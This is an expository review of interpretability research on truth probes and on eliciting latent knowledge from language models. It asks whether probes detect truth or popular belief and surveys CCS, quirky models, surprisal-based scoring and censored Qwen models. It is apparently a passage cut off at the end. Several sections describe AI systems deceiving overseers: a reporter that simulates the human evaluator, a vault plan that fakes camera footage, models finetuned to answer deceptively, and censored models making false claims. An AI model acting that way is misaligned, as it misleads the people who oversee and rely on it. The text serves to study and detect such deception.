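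These documents imitated news articles, textbooks and other factual writing, so they are closer to a hoax, or to a story copied to a web page without its title, than to ordinary fiction. The original model's results are better evidence about ordinary fiction. Its pretraining data almost certainly included a lot of text set at Hogwarts, yet it gave famous fictional things an average probability of only 0.2% of being real. Reviews, interviews and encyclopedia entries probably help, since they describe Hogwarts as part of a series of novels, but an obscure story may have no such documents written about it.

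The high score on invented names is harder to interpret. The original model had presumably never seen "orrenite", so it could have answered correctly by calling anything unfamiliar fictional. Finetuning on confident documents about unfamiliar things may have weakened that habit without affecting how the model separates fact from fiction in general. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by also testing rarely mentioned real things, such as small villages and minor rivers, and places that appear only in little-known novels. A model that relies on familiarity would call the villages fictional, and might accept places from the novels if it had read about them often enough.

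## Do truth probes find truth or what is commonly said?

Truth probes test for signs of truth or falsehood in a model's activations rather than in its answers. Researchers often treat their output as a measure of what the model believes. But in most collections of test statements, the true statements are also the ones people write and believe, so a probe could score well by tracking how probable, familiar or popular a claim is. Some probes clearly respond to more than the probability of the wording, but it is much less clear that they separate truth from popular belief.

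### How to build a truth probe

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) started with simple statements made from templates, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China" and "The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'to imagine'". About half were true. They picked each wrong country in proportion to how often it appeared in the true statements, so that a probe could not do well just by learning that sentences ending in "China" tend to be true.

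They then ran each statement through a LLaMA-2 model and recorded the model's activations at one layer, at the final full stop. They chose the full stop because of an experiment in which they asked the model whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true, then replaced some of its activations with those from the same sentence about Toronto. Replacing the activations at the end of the sentence pushed the model towards answering "TRUE", so information about the whole statement seems to collect there.

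The simplest probe takes the difference between two averages:

direction = average activations of true statements − average activations of false statements

score = σ(direction · x)

Here x is the list of activations for a new statement, after subtracting the average for the whole dataset. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (2, 1) for true statements and (−2, −1) for false ones. The direction would be (4, 2). A new statement with x = (0.5, −0.2) would give 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.6. Its score would be σ(1.6) ≈ 0.83, so the probe would classify it as true.

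Many researchers instead use logistic regression, which finds the direction that best separates the labelled examples. This direction can tilt away from the truth direction when another feature overlaps with truth, because the tilt reduces interference from that feature.

A probe that works on new statements about cities may have learned something specific to cities, so it is more important to test it on a different topic. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and the matching "smaller than" statements. In the models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, these probes correctly classified more than 95% of statements about what Spanish words mean in English. Comparing numbers has little in common with Spanish vocabulary, so the probes must have found something fairly general.

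### Separating truth from probable wording

That general feature could still be probability. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between the truth of each statement and the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gave to its wording. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rise together, and −1 would mean that one always falls as the other rises.

| Statements | Correlation between truth and probability |
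|---|---|
| City locations | 0.85 |
| City locations with "not" | −0.63 |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 |
| Spanish translations with "not" | −0.89 |

The signs flip for the same reason that BERT completed "Birds cannot" with "fly". The model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, so a probe that tracked only probability would do very well on plain statements and badly on negated ones.

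Marks and Tegmark trained a probe to distinguish likely from unlikely text, using 10,000 passages that made no factual claim and ended in either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. This probe did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on some datasets where the true statements were less probable. Probes trained on city statements and their negations also worked on negated translations, so they must be using something besides the probability of the text.

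What a probe detects may depend on the model and the layer. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements about cities separated in one direction when the statements were plain and in the opposite direction when they were negated, as they would if the model were representing how closely Beijing is associated with China. The two directions aligned only in later layers. Similarly, true and false "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in that model but in the same direction in the largest one. A probe on a small model or an early layer could therefore easily detect association instead of truth.

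A probe can also detect information that the model never uses. Marks and Tegmark therefore changed the activations and checked whether the model's answers changed. They showed the model a Spanish translation and asked whether it was true, adding the probe's direction to the activations if the statement was false and subtracting it if the statement was true. For false statements, they calculated:

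effect = (gap after the change − gap before) / (gap for true statements − gap before)

The gap is the model's probability of answering "TRUE" minus its probability of answering "FALSE". An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means the model was as confident in the false statements as it normally is in true ones. The table shows the results for difference-of-averages probes.

| Probe's training data | 13 billion, false to true | 13 billion, true to false | 70 billion, false to true | 70 billion, true to false |
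|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| City locations, with and without "not" | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger than and smaller than | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The models evidently use these directions, or something close to them, when they judge statements. But in the last row, a direction learned from text with no facts in it was more effective at making the largest model judge false statements as true than the directions from two of the truth datasets. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain this, but suggest that it may be because truth and probability nearly coincide in plain Spanish translations. If so, the experiment was poorly suited to telling them apart, and negated translations would have been a better choice.

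They also acknowledge that all their statements were uncontroversial, so their results cannot distinguish truth from what people commonly believe.

### Why labels can't settle the matter

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested Azaria and Mitchell's earlier probe design, a small neural network, on a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. They trained the probe on several topics and tested it on another. The ranges below cover three layers of the model.

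| Test statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% |
| Negated facts, with almost no negations in training | 37–41% |
| Negated facts, after training on the plain versions and on negated claims about companies | 53–60% |

A probe that scores 37% on negated statements, where guessing would get 50%, errs systematically. Given "Earth doesn't orbit the Sun", it is probably responding to the association between "Earth" and "orbit the Sun" while ignoring "doesn't".

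Better training data fixes much of this. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a direction trained on statements about cities and translations, along with their negations. In Qwen3-32B, it ranked every true statement above every false one, among both plain and negated statements. On 200 new statements in each of 15 models, it ranked a random true statement above a random false one 94% to 100% of the time, with a median of 96%. However, with a threshold strict enough to allow only 1% false alarms, it caught only half the cases it should have. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on single statements also work on pairs joined by "and" and, less well, on pairs joined by "or".

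Claims that are neither true nor false are harder for probes to classify. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 16 models and found that last-token probes trained only on true and false statements often classified such claims as true or false.

Levinstein and Herrmann have a deeper objection, which more negations would not answer. To train a probe, researchers need statements they can label without dispute. That rules out most interesting cases and leaves statements that are true, easy to verify online, acceptable to say and widely believed. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" or "asserted in textbooks" would score nearly the same as one that detected truth. It might even score better, because some labels reflect popular belief. For example, one dataset they used counts the claim that humans have five senses as a scientific fact, though it is not unambiguously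 true.

An accurate probe need not reveal the model's own beliefs. Suppose your uncle is always wrong about the stock market. You could make excellent forecasts by reversing his advice, but those forecasts would not be his beliefs, because he doesn't act on them. The experiments that change a model's activations partly answer this worry by showing that the direction a probe finds affects what the model does. They don't show whether that direction tracks truth or common belief, since whether a model writes "TRUE" might well depend on a representation of what people believe.

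### Searching without labels

If labels are the problem, one could try to do without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposes contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true.

The method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It records the activations for each version and subtracts the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and likewise for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word comes last. It then trains a probe to give each version a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no), by minimising:

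loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term is lowest when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second keeps the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. If p(yes) is 0.9 and p(no) is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and if they are 1 and 0, it is zero. The loss doesn't use the right answers, so it can't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

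Across five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In another test, the prompt included wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that CCS had found something more stable than the model's next-word predictions.

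But many things besides truth are consistent in this way. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can achieve a perfect loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question. For example, a probe could set p(yes) to 1 and p(no) to 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and do the reverse otherwise. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every question. The same is true of a probe that tracks whether most people would say yes.

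The proof shows only that such probes could exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether training finds them. They asked the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model whether film reviews were positive and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the reviewer's.

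Farquhar and colleagues also used a subtler prompt, in which Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then reproduced her wrong answers about companies but remained accurate on other topics. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may not track Alice's beliefs. In the film review experiment, the probes might only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" matched the one she had used.

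Levinstein and Herrmann got a similar result with plain statements and their negations. Their CCS probes reached a low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate. At the last layer, the average score was 0.97 for plain statements and 0.04 for negated ones, so the probes had mostly learned to spot negation. The subtraction step was supposed to prevent this. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that even when this step works, the most prominent remaining difference may not be knowledge.

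These experiments refute the claim that consistency alone picks out truth. Labels would exclude "Banana" and "Shed", but not popular belief. Farquhar and colleagues argue that representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe is useful to a model trained on the internet, because it helps the model predict what they write. A representation of what most people believe would be at least as useful.

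### Probes inside a conversation

So far, the statements have mostly stood alone. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested how several kinds of probe, including CCS, respond when other sentences come before a statement, using models with 7 billion to 13 billion parameters. A probe should score "The children are wet" as more likely after "Four children are playing in some water", but its score should not change after an unrelated sentence or random characters. The scores generally responded to relevant context, but irrelevant context often changed them too.

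Some sensitivity to context is reasonable, because nobody could judge whether the children are wet without knowing which children. But a model can either accept what an earlier sentence says or rely on its own view of whether that sentence is true. The choice matters for a novel, where Frodo's return to the Shire is true according to the text. When Schouten and colleagues moved the first sentence's activations along the probe's direction, the second sentence's score also changed, so models seem to use this direction when they draw conclusions from one sentence about the next. If so, a probe partly measures what follows from the surrounding text.

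Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three models answer questions both as ordinary assistants and as characters such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the *Star Trek* Federation. They then placed the true and false answers after the same character's prompt, so that a probe couldn't use the prompt to tell them apart.

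They also built datasets in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes the wrong answer more probable. In another, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The choices are "(13)" and "[11]", so only the wrong answer follows the formatting instruction.

The table shows how often each probe ranked a true answer above a false one in Llama 3.3 70B. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe always ranked the false answer higher.

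| Probe's training data | Same character prompt | Wrong answer more probable | Wrong answer follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated statements | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| Statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| Chat-format statements plus questions that the model must answer wrongly | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

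In the first two rows, training on negations kept the probes favoring the true answer even when it was the less likely one. But both probes nearly always preferred "[11]" to "(13)". In ordinary training data, the true answer is also the one the model is supposed to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that a probe fitted to data where the two always coincide can't distinguish them, even if the model represents both.

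Von Klinski and colleagues trained the probe in the last row on data chosen to make it pass the probability and instruction tests, so its perfect scores on them are unsurprising. Its score on the characters is better evidence, because it was not trained on any characters. But in Gemma 4, an older probe passed all three of their conflict tests almost perfectly and then scored 0.171 on the characters, so there are probably other confounds that nobody has identified.

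None of this tests popular belief. The wrong answers were probable because of earlier examples in the prompt, not because people often write them. Von Klinski and colleagues also discarded every question the model got wrong as an ordinary assistant, which would have removed any misconception the model shares.

### A direction that works across many datasets

One reply to all these objections is to train a probe on so many kinds of data that only truth fits them all. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, first showed why a single dataset is not enough. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA got 82% right on that benchmark but 54% on eight other datasets, close to guessing. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63% on both TruthfulQA and the other eight.

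They then assembled more than 40 datasets covering tasks from trivia to summarisation. A probe trained on this mixture was about 70% accurate on kinds of task that were not in its training data, and clearly beat a method that judged answers by their probability. The variety of datasets mattered far more than the number of examples in each, and about ten examples per dataset were enough for good results. A post on LessWrong, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, compared many combinations of training data, method and layer in a 13-billion-parameter model. On new datasets, 36% of the combinations kept more than 80% of the accuracy of a probe trained directly on those datasets, and the best kept 92%.

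These results make it unlikely that every truth probe has learned a quirk of its own training set. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that probes track what is commonly said, because all the datasets can share that confound. In the mixture of 40, many of the false answers were picked at random or written by GPT models. Hardly anybody believes a randomly chosen wrong answer, so the true answers still tend to be the ones people would give. The machine-written answers may also differ from the real ones in style.

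Learning to predict text could plausibly produce such a direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on text where true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false near false. Distinguishing the two kinds of text helped the model predict what came next. It memorised individual facts quickly, then much more slowly learned to separate true from false along a single direction. The team found a similar pattern in ordinary pretrained models.

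This mechanism rewards a model for knowing which claims tend to appear together. If textbooks repeat a mistake alongside many facts, the mistake should end up on the "true" side. The equation experiments on personas had the same limitation, since nothing in the text showed which group of writers was right.

### Claims that an era believed

Historical errors let researchers vary belief while keeping truth fixed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* used ten historical figures and five general types of person from the past. For each, the researchers collected 120 "era-believed" claims, which are false but which the person would probably have accepted. Darwin, for example, would have agreed that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. The researchers also collected 120 "era-false" claims that the person would have rejected, on matching topics.

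Researchers trained truth probes on Marks and Tegmark's statements and applied them to Llama 3.3 70B. Even when the model was playing the characters, the probes gave similar scores to errors that people of the time believed and errors that they would have dismissed. The researchers also trained a separate probe to tell the two kinds of errors apart, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction. The model therefore represents what people of the time believed, but the truth probes don't measure it.

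Playing a character also moved the scores of era-believed claims only slightly towards those of true ones. On a scale where simple false statements average 0 and simple true ones average 1, finetuning Llama to speak as the characters raised the score of era-believed claims by 0.05, to 0.43. Claims true in both periods scored 0.86. A score of 0.43 is surprisingly high for false claims, perhaps because a discarded scientific theory sounds more plausible than a statement that puts a city in the wrong country. The characters' views did have some influence, since role-play consistently lowered the scores of era-believed claims less than those of era-false ones.

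The models' behaviour broadly agreed with the probes. When challenged, the finetuned characters defended 14% of era-believed claims and 65% of claims that were true in both periods. A more intensive method of character training raised the rate for era-believed claims to 62% and moved the probe scores further, by 0.12. Within a character, the model defended claims with higher probe scores more often, though the link was weak.

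Probes trained on one text format can fail on another. The researchers trained theirs on bare statements. In the chat format, the probes for layers 24 to 30 of Llama did no better than chance, but the probe for layer 56 still ranked true statements above false ones 92% of the time.

This is the best evidence so far that truth probes don't simply detect what people believe, but it concerns beliefs that have died out. Modern text usually mentions the aether to explain that it doesn't exist. The great majority of today's text may therefore reject a claim that most physicists accepted in 1880, in which case truth and popular opinion still agree. The study doesn't show how probes handle errors that are still popular.

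### A test with four kinds of claim

To show whether a probe detects truth or what is commonly said, a test set needs claims that are true and common, true and rare, false and common, and false and rare. Claims of all four kinds can be written about a single topic, such as goldfish.

| | People often state it | People rarely state it |
|---|---|---|
| True | A goldfish is a fish | A goldfish weighs less than a piano |
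| False | A goldfish's memory lasts three seconds | A goldfish weighs more than a piano |

Ordinary test sets consist mostly of claims from the top left and bottom right. Suppose a probe's average score rises by t when a claim is true and by f when people often state it. The difference between those two cells is then t + f, and no amount of such data can show how much is due to each. All four cells together separate them:

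t = [(true and common − false and common) + (true and rare − false and rare)] / 2

f = [(true and common − true and rare) + (false and common − false and rare)] / 2

In an invented example, a probe averages 0.9 on claims that are true and common, 0.7 on true and rare ones, 0.6 on false and common ones, and 0.2 on false and rare ones. An ordinary test, which compares only the first group with the last, would show a large gap of 0.7. Comparing all four groups would show that truth accounts for 0.4 of that gap and frequency for 0.3.

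If a rarely stated truth is obscure, such as the birthplace of a minor poet, a low probe score might only mean that the model doesn't know it. Facts that go unstated because they are obvious, an effect of reporting bias, are better test cases. Almost nobody writes that a goldfish weighs less than a piano, but a capable model can work it out.

Common falsehoods need to be sorted by whether the model believes them. If the model asserts that goldfish have a three-second memory, reasons from that claim and defends it, then a high probe score correctly reflects its belief, even though the claim is false. Slocum and colleagues' planted claims were mostly of this kind, so their high scores can't show whether the probe tracks belief or repetition. The informative cases are misconceptions that people often repeat but the model consistently rejects. A high score on these would suggest that the probe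 tracks popularity rather than belief.

Researchers would also have to count assertions rather than mentions, because a myth can be common in text mainly through denials. They could do this with a model whose training corpus is public. They could also use a survey to measure how many people believe each claim, since people can believe things they seldom write down. Adding negated versions of every claim would help control for the probability of the wording.

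It would be worth training one probe on the usual simple statements and another on a separate sample from all four cells. If only the second probe passes, the model represents the difference between true and popular claims, but the usual training statements lead probes to the wrong direction. If neither passes, the model may not represent the difference in a form that a linear probe can find.

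## Can a model report what it knows when text is wrong?

Truth probes are one way to find out what a model knows without relying on its answers. An alternative is to train the model to answer honestly, but this requires people to mark its answers, and they can mark reliably only what they can check. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report its latent knowledge, meaning facts that it has worked out but that its trainers can't observe.

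### A translator and a human simulator

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes camera footage and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People can't follow complicated plans, so they judge each one by its predicted footage. A plan that ends with the diamond gone and a convincing picture of it in front of the camera would look like a success. But the predictor must have represented the trick in some form to predict that footage.

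The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. People train it on situations simple enough that they can be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator puts into words what the predictor has calculated. A human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the footage. The table shows their answers to the question "Is the diamond still in the room?"

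| What happens | Used in training? | Person's answer | Translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond past the camera | Yes | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes a crooked photo over the lens | Yes | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a perfect fake image | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The reporters give the same answers in every training case, so they have the same loss and the data doesn't favour the translator. Adding cases like the last one would make things worse, because the person would label them "yes" and training would penalise the translator for correctly answering "no".

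*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned this argument into two theorems. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and a model can learn their pattern, every model that performs as well as possible will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator. The second theorem assumes a training method that doesn't favour one model over another when they perform equally well. Real training does favour some models, though nobody knows whether it favours translators. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that use a model's internals as well as its behaviour.

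### Why skewed text makes this harder

The vault's predictor learned from video, which didn't particularly require it to model what people believe. A language model learns to predict people's statements, so it already has much of what a human simulator needs. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that translation would be the most natural way for a reporter to answer, because the predictor has already built up an understanding of the situation. This argument seems weaker for a language model, which has also built up an understanding of what people would say.

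The people labelling the answers have often read text like that in the corpus, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose they label 1,000 statements and get 30 wrong, and that both reporters give a probability of 0.99 to whichever answer they favour. If the 30 mistakes are popular misconceptions, the human simulator predicts them all and has an average loss of about 0.01. The translator gives only 0.01 to each of those 30 labels, so its average loss is about 0.15. If the mistakes are random slips, neither reporter can predict them and both have a loss of about 0.15. Krestnikov found a similar contrast in small models, where correct answers had an advantage over errors only when the models could not predict the errors.

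A human simulator that has read both textbooks and forums could imitate a careful expert instead of an average person, and would then give false answers only where experts are wrong. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) builds on this idea. It trains a model under oversight of varying quality, tells the model how good the oversight is, and asks for the judgement of an ideal evaluator when the model is in use. This could help if better evaluators make fewer of the relevant mistakes. It would be less useful for a misconception that the best evaluators share with the worst, because the labels would contain no evidence of the error.

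### When there is something to elicit

Even a perfect translator can report only what the model has worked out. When text is misleading or incomplete, the model may be in one of three positions.

**The model has inferred the truth, although people mostly write something else.** A corpus may often repeat that a goldfish's memory lasts three seconds but also describe goldfish that remembered learned tasks for weeks. A capable model could infer from those descriptions that the claim is false and still answer "three seconds". Elicitation can help most in such cases. For example, Google's PaLM correctly named the typical colours of far more objects after seeing five solved examples.

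**When text leaves a fact out**, a model can sometimes still work it out, such as that a goldfish weighs less than a piano. People can label such obvious facts correctly, so ordinary training may be enough to get the model to report them. It is harder when the model can infer something that neither the text nor the labellers can supply, like the location of the diamond.

A model sometimes has no basis for knowing the truth. If it has only counts of how often text mentions lateness, it can't tell what share of people arrive late. A model trained only on text from before doctors accepted that germs cause disease may sincerely attribute cholera to bad air. A translator that reported this belief accurately would give a false account of what causes cholera.

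Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the model considers most probable. They prove that the two are the same when a model is capable enough and has enough information to infer the right answer. Without that information, training a model to be more honest won't make its answer true.

A wrong answer looks the same in all three positions, so to test elicitation, researchers need cases with independent evidence that the model has learned the correct answer. They can produce such cases by creating the error themselves.

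### Models that answer as Alice or Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, finetuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" appeared. With "Bob" in the prompt, for example, the models learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, and to judge whether a film or product review was positive by looking for words on a list. The researchers finetuned each of eight base models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on 12 sets of questions, which produced 96 models.

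They trained probes on prompts with Alice's name and tested them on prompts with Bob's to see whether the probes would still give the right answer or switch to whatever the model was about to output. In a harder test, they trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a situation in which people can check only easy answers and the model gets hard ones wrong.

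The measure of success was the share of the gap between Bob's and Alice's performance that a probe recovered:

gap recovered = (probe's score − Bob's score) / (Alice's score − Bob's score)

Each score is the chance of ranking a correct statement above an incorrect one. Bob's and Alice's scores come from probes trained on their own answers. In the harder test, Bob scored 0.53, Alice scored 0.87 and the best probe scored 0.79, so the probe recovered about three quarters of the gap between Bob and Alice. The table shows three of the methods, including contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction that assigns opposite labels to opposite answers.

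| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones | All questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89% | 75% | not tested |
| Difference of averages | 85% | 72% | not tested |
| CCS | 66% | 54% | 15% |

The models evidently still represented the right answer when they were about to give Bob's. This was clearest in the middle layers, because probes on later layers sometimes matched the models' output instead of the right answer.

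The last column shows that CCS, which doesn't need labels, did far worse when its training data included all the questions. Perhaps the mixture gave it other consistent patterns to find, such as Bob's answers. The result is discouraging because the main attraction of methods that don't need labels is that researchers can train them on questions nobody can answer.

In the reverse test, probes trained to predict Bob's answers tended to keep predicting them when the prompt named Alice. So the models represented both sets of answers regardless of the name in the prompt, and the labels determined which set a probe learned to predict. By the same logic, a probe trained on labels full of popular misconceptions could become a human simulator.

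Bob's errors differ in several ways from those models learn from skewed text. The researchers added them in a short round of finetuning, after the models had learned a great deal from pretraining. A model that picked up a misconception in pretraining may never have learned the correct answer as well. Bob's name also appears in every prompt where the model will be wrong, but a question about goldfish contains no such marker. Finally, most of Bob's rules are mistakes that no person would make.

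Bob comes closest to a popular mistake on questions about regional capitals, where he names the region's largest city. People make the same kind of mistake when they name Sydney as the capital of Australia. But the models had trouble learning Bob's answers to these questions, and his score was almost as high as Alice's (0.89 against 0.93 in the harder test). The gap was too small to measure how much of it a probe recovered. Mallen and colleagues also point out that a model might always use a method that doesn't track the truth and go wrong only on questions that people can't check, a case their experiments don't cover.

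### Favouring surprisingly likely answers

Another approach uses only the probabilities a model gives to possible answers. It is based on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method for surveying people that the economist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004. The method gives higher scores to answers that are more common than respondents predicted. Someone who knows an unusual fact can therefore score higher by reporting it than by giving the answer they expect everyone else to give.

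Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, adapted this idea by comparing an answer's probability after the question with its probability in general:

score = P(answer, given the question) / P(answer, given only "?")

One of Goel's examples is the question of which Dutch city has the headquarters of the government. The answer is The Hague, but Amsterdam is larger and people write about it more. With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

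| Answer | Probability after the question | Probability after "?" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0.50 | 0.010 | 50 |
| The Hague | 0.40 | 0.002 | 200 |

A model that picks the most probable answer outputs Amsterdam. The Hague scores higher because dividing by the general probability removes the advantage Amsterdam gets from being mentioned so often elsewhere.

Dividing by an answer's general probability corrects for what people write about too much in general, but it can't remove a falsehood that people attach to one particular question. Suppose "three seconds" has a probability of 0.30 after a question about goldfish memory and 0.0003 in general, while the correct answer, "several months", has 0.10 and 0.0002. The scores are 1,000 and 500, so the myth still scores higher.

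Goel tested the method on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of questions about popular misconceptions, by having models choose from its lists of true and false answers. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the model chose a true answer. The middle column shows the results after adjusting each answer's probability for its length, because each added word makes an answer less probable.

| Model | Most probable answer | Most probable, adjusted for length | Surprisingly likely answer |
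|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 36 | 36 | 52 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 34 | 54 | 58 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 43 | 55 | 59 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 37 | 51 | 58 |

The largest gain was 24 points, for LLaMA-2 7B. But that model gained 20 points from adjusting for length alone, so most of the improvement may have little to do with surprise. Adjusting for length made no difference for GPT-2 XL, and the new method still improved it by 16 points.

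Goel also noticed that accuracy on TruthfulQA could rise further if the method gave even more weight to answers that are improbable in general, to the point of nearly ignoring the question. A method that ignores the question can't be retrieving knowledge about it, so some of Goel's gain probably comes from the recognisable style of the benchmark's true answers. On two tests of common sense, where this style should matter less, the method usually helped slightly and almost never did harm.

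The results also varied a lot by category. For LLaMA-2 7B, accuracy rose from 4% to 74% on questions that invite confusion between people, where a famous name might well have an unfair advantage. It fell from 86% to 29% on questions about logical falsehoods, such as whether all real numbers are real numbers, and from 75% to 8% on questions about misinformation. Many of the misinformation questions have "I have no comment" as the accepted answer, which suits almost any question, so no particular question makes it unusually likely.

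Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used a related idea to train models. Several models answer the same question, and another model, called the expert, predicts each answer before and after seeing one of the others. An answer scores well if it helps the expert:

score = log P(other model's answer, given this answer) − log P(other model's answer)

If seeing one answer raises the expert's probability for another from 0.1 to 0.4, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. The researchers first finetuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model of that size, or even one with 7 billion parameters, to judge the answers directly worked less well.

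Qiu and colleagues prove that answering honestly is a model's best strategy when the other models are honest too and all of them start with the same expectations. With a large and varied group of models, this remains approximately true even if their expectations differ. The proof doesn't cover models that collude, and a model that honestly reports its own answer can still be wrong. Models trained on much the same web pages would tend to share the belief that goldfish have a three-second memory, so answering "three seconds" would predict the others' answers very well.

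### Facts that models are trained to withhold

Some publicly available models give false answers that, unlike Bob's mistakes, nobody planted for an experiment. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often refuse to answer questions on these topics or make false claims, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they must have some of the relevant knowledge.

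The researchers had another model, GPT-5.2, generate questions on 12 topics, and chose 90 that one of the Qwen3 models tended to answer inaccurately. They also collected more than 1,500 facts that good answers could mention. They then tried to get two Qwen3 models to reveal those facts. Three approaches worked best:

- leaving out the usual chat formatting and having the model continue a document in which an "Unbiased AI" answers the question
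- putting 16 correctly answered questions on other subjects in the prompt
- finetuning the model on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with the censored topics

Across ten answers to each question, the smaller Qwen model revealed 26% of the facts before honesty finetuning and 73% after. The training examples contained none of these facts, so the model must have learned them earlier. The two approaches that only change the prompt also worked well on three much larger Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1. But no approach removed every false answer.

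Some of these methods may work by disrupting the censorship rather than by making the model more honest. Filling the prompt with ordinary conversations also helped, as did finetuning on general instructions and responses.

Detecting the false answers was easier than preventing them. A model asked to judge the accuracy of its own answer, presented as another model's, did nearly as well as an uncensored model. Truth probes did about as well in the smaller Qwen model and worse in the larger one.

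This is better evidence than the Alice and Bob experiments that elicitation works on errors in real products, but it is less relevant to errors in text. The Qwen models presumably learned the facts from their pretraining text, and later training taught the models not to repeat those facts. Removing the effect of the later training brings back what the text contained. If the text had been wrong, the same methods might have brought back the falsehood.

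The test couldn't reveal such a case anyway, because its list of facts came from another language model, GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers kept only facts that appeared in at least 3 of its 20 answers to a question and that a Google model confirmed. This is a reasonable way to collect well-documented facts, but a Qwen model would be scored as wrong if it correctly contradicted a mistake that the other two models shared.

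### Letting a model label its own examples

If human labels lead to a human simulator, one alternative is to have the model supply the labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, describe a method called Internal Coherence Maximization. It searches for a set of true and false labels that fit together well according to the model:

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

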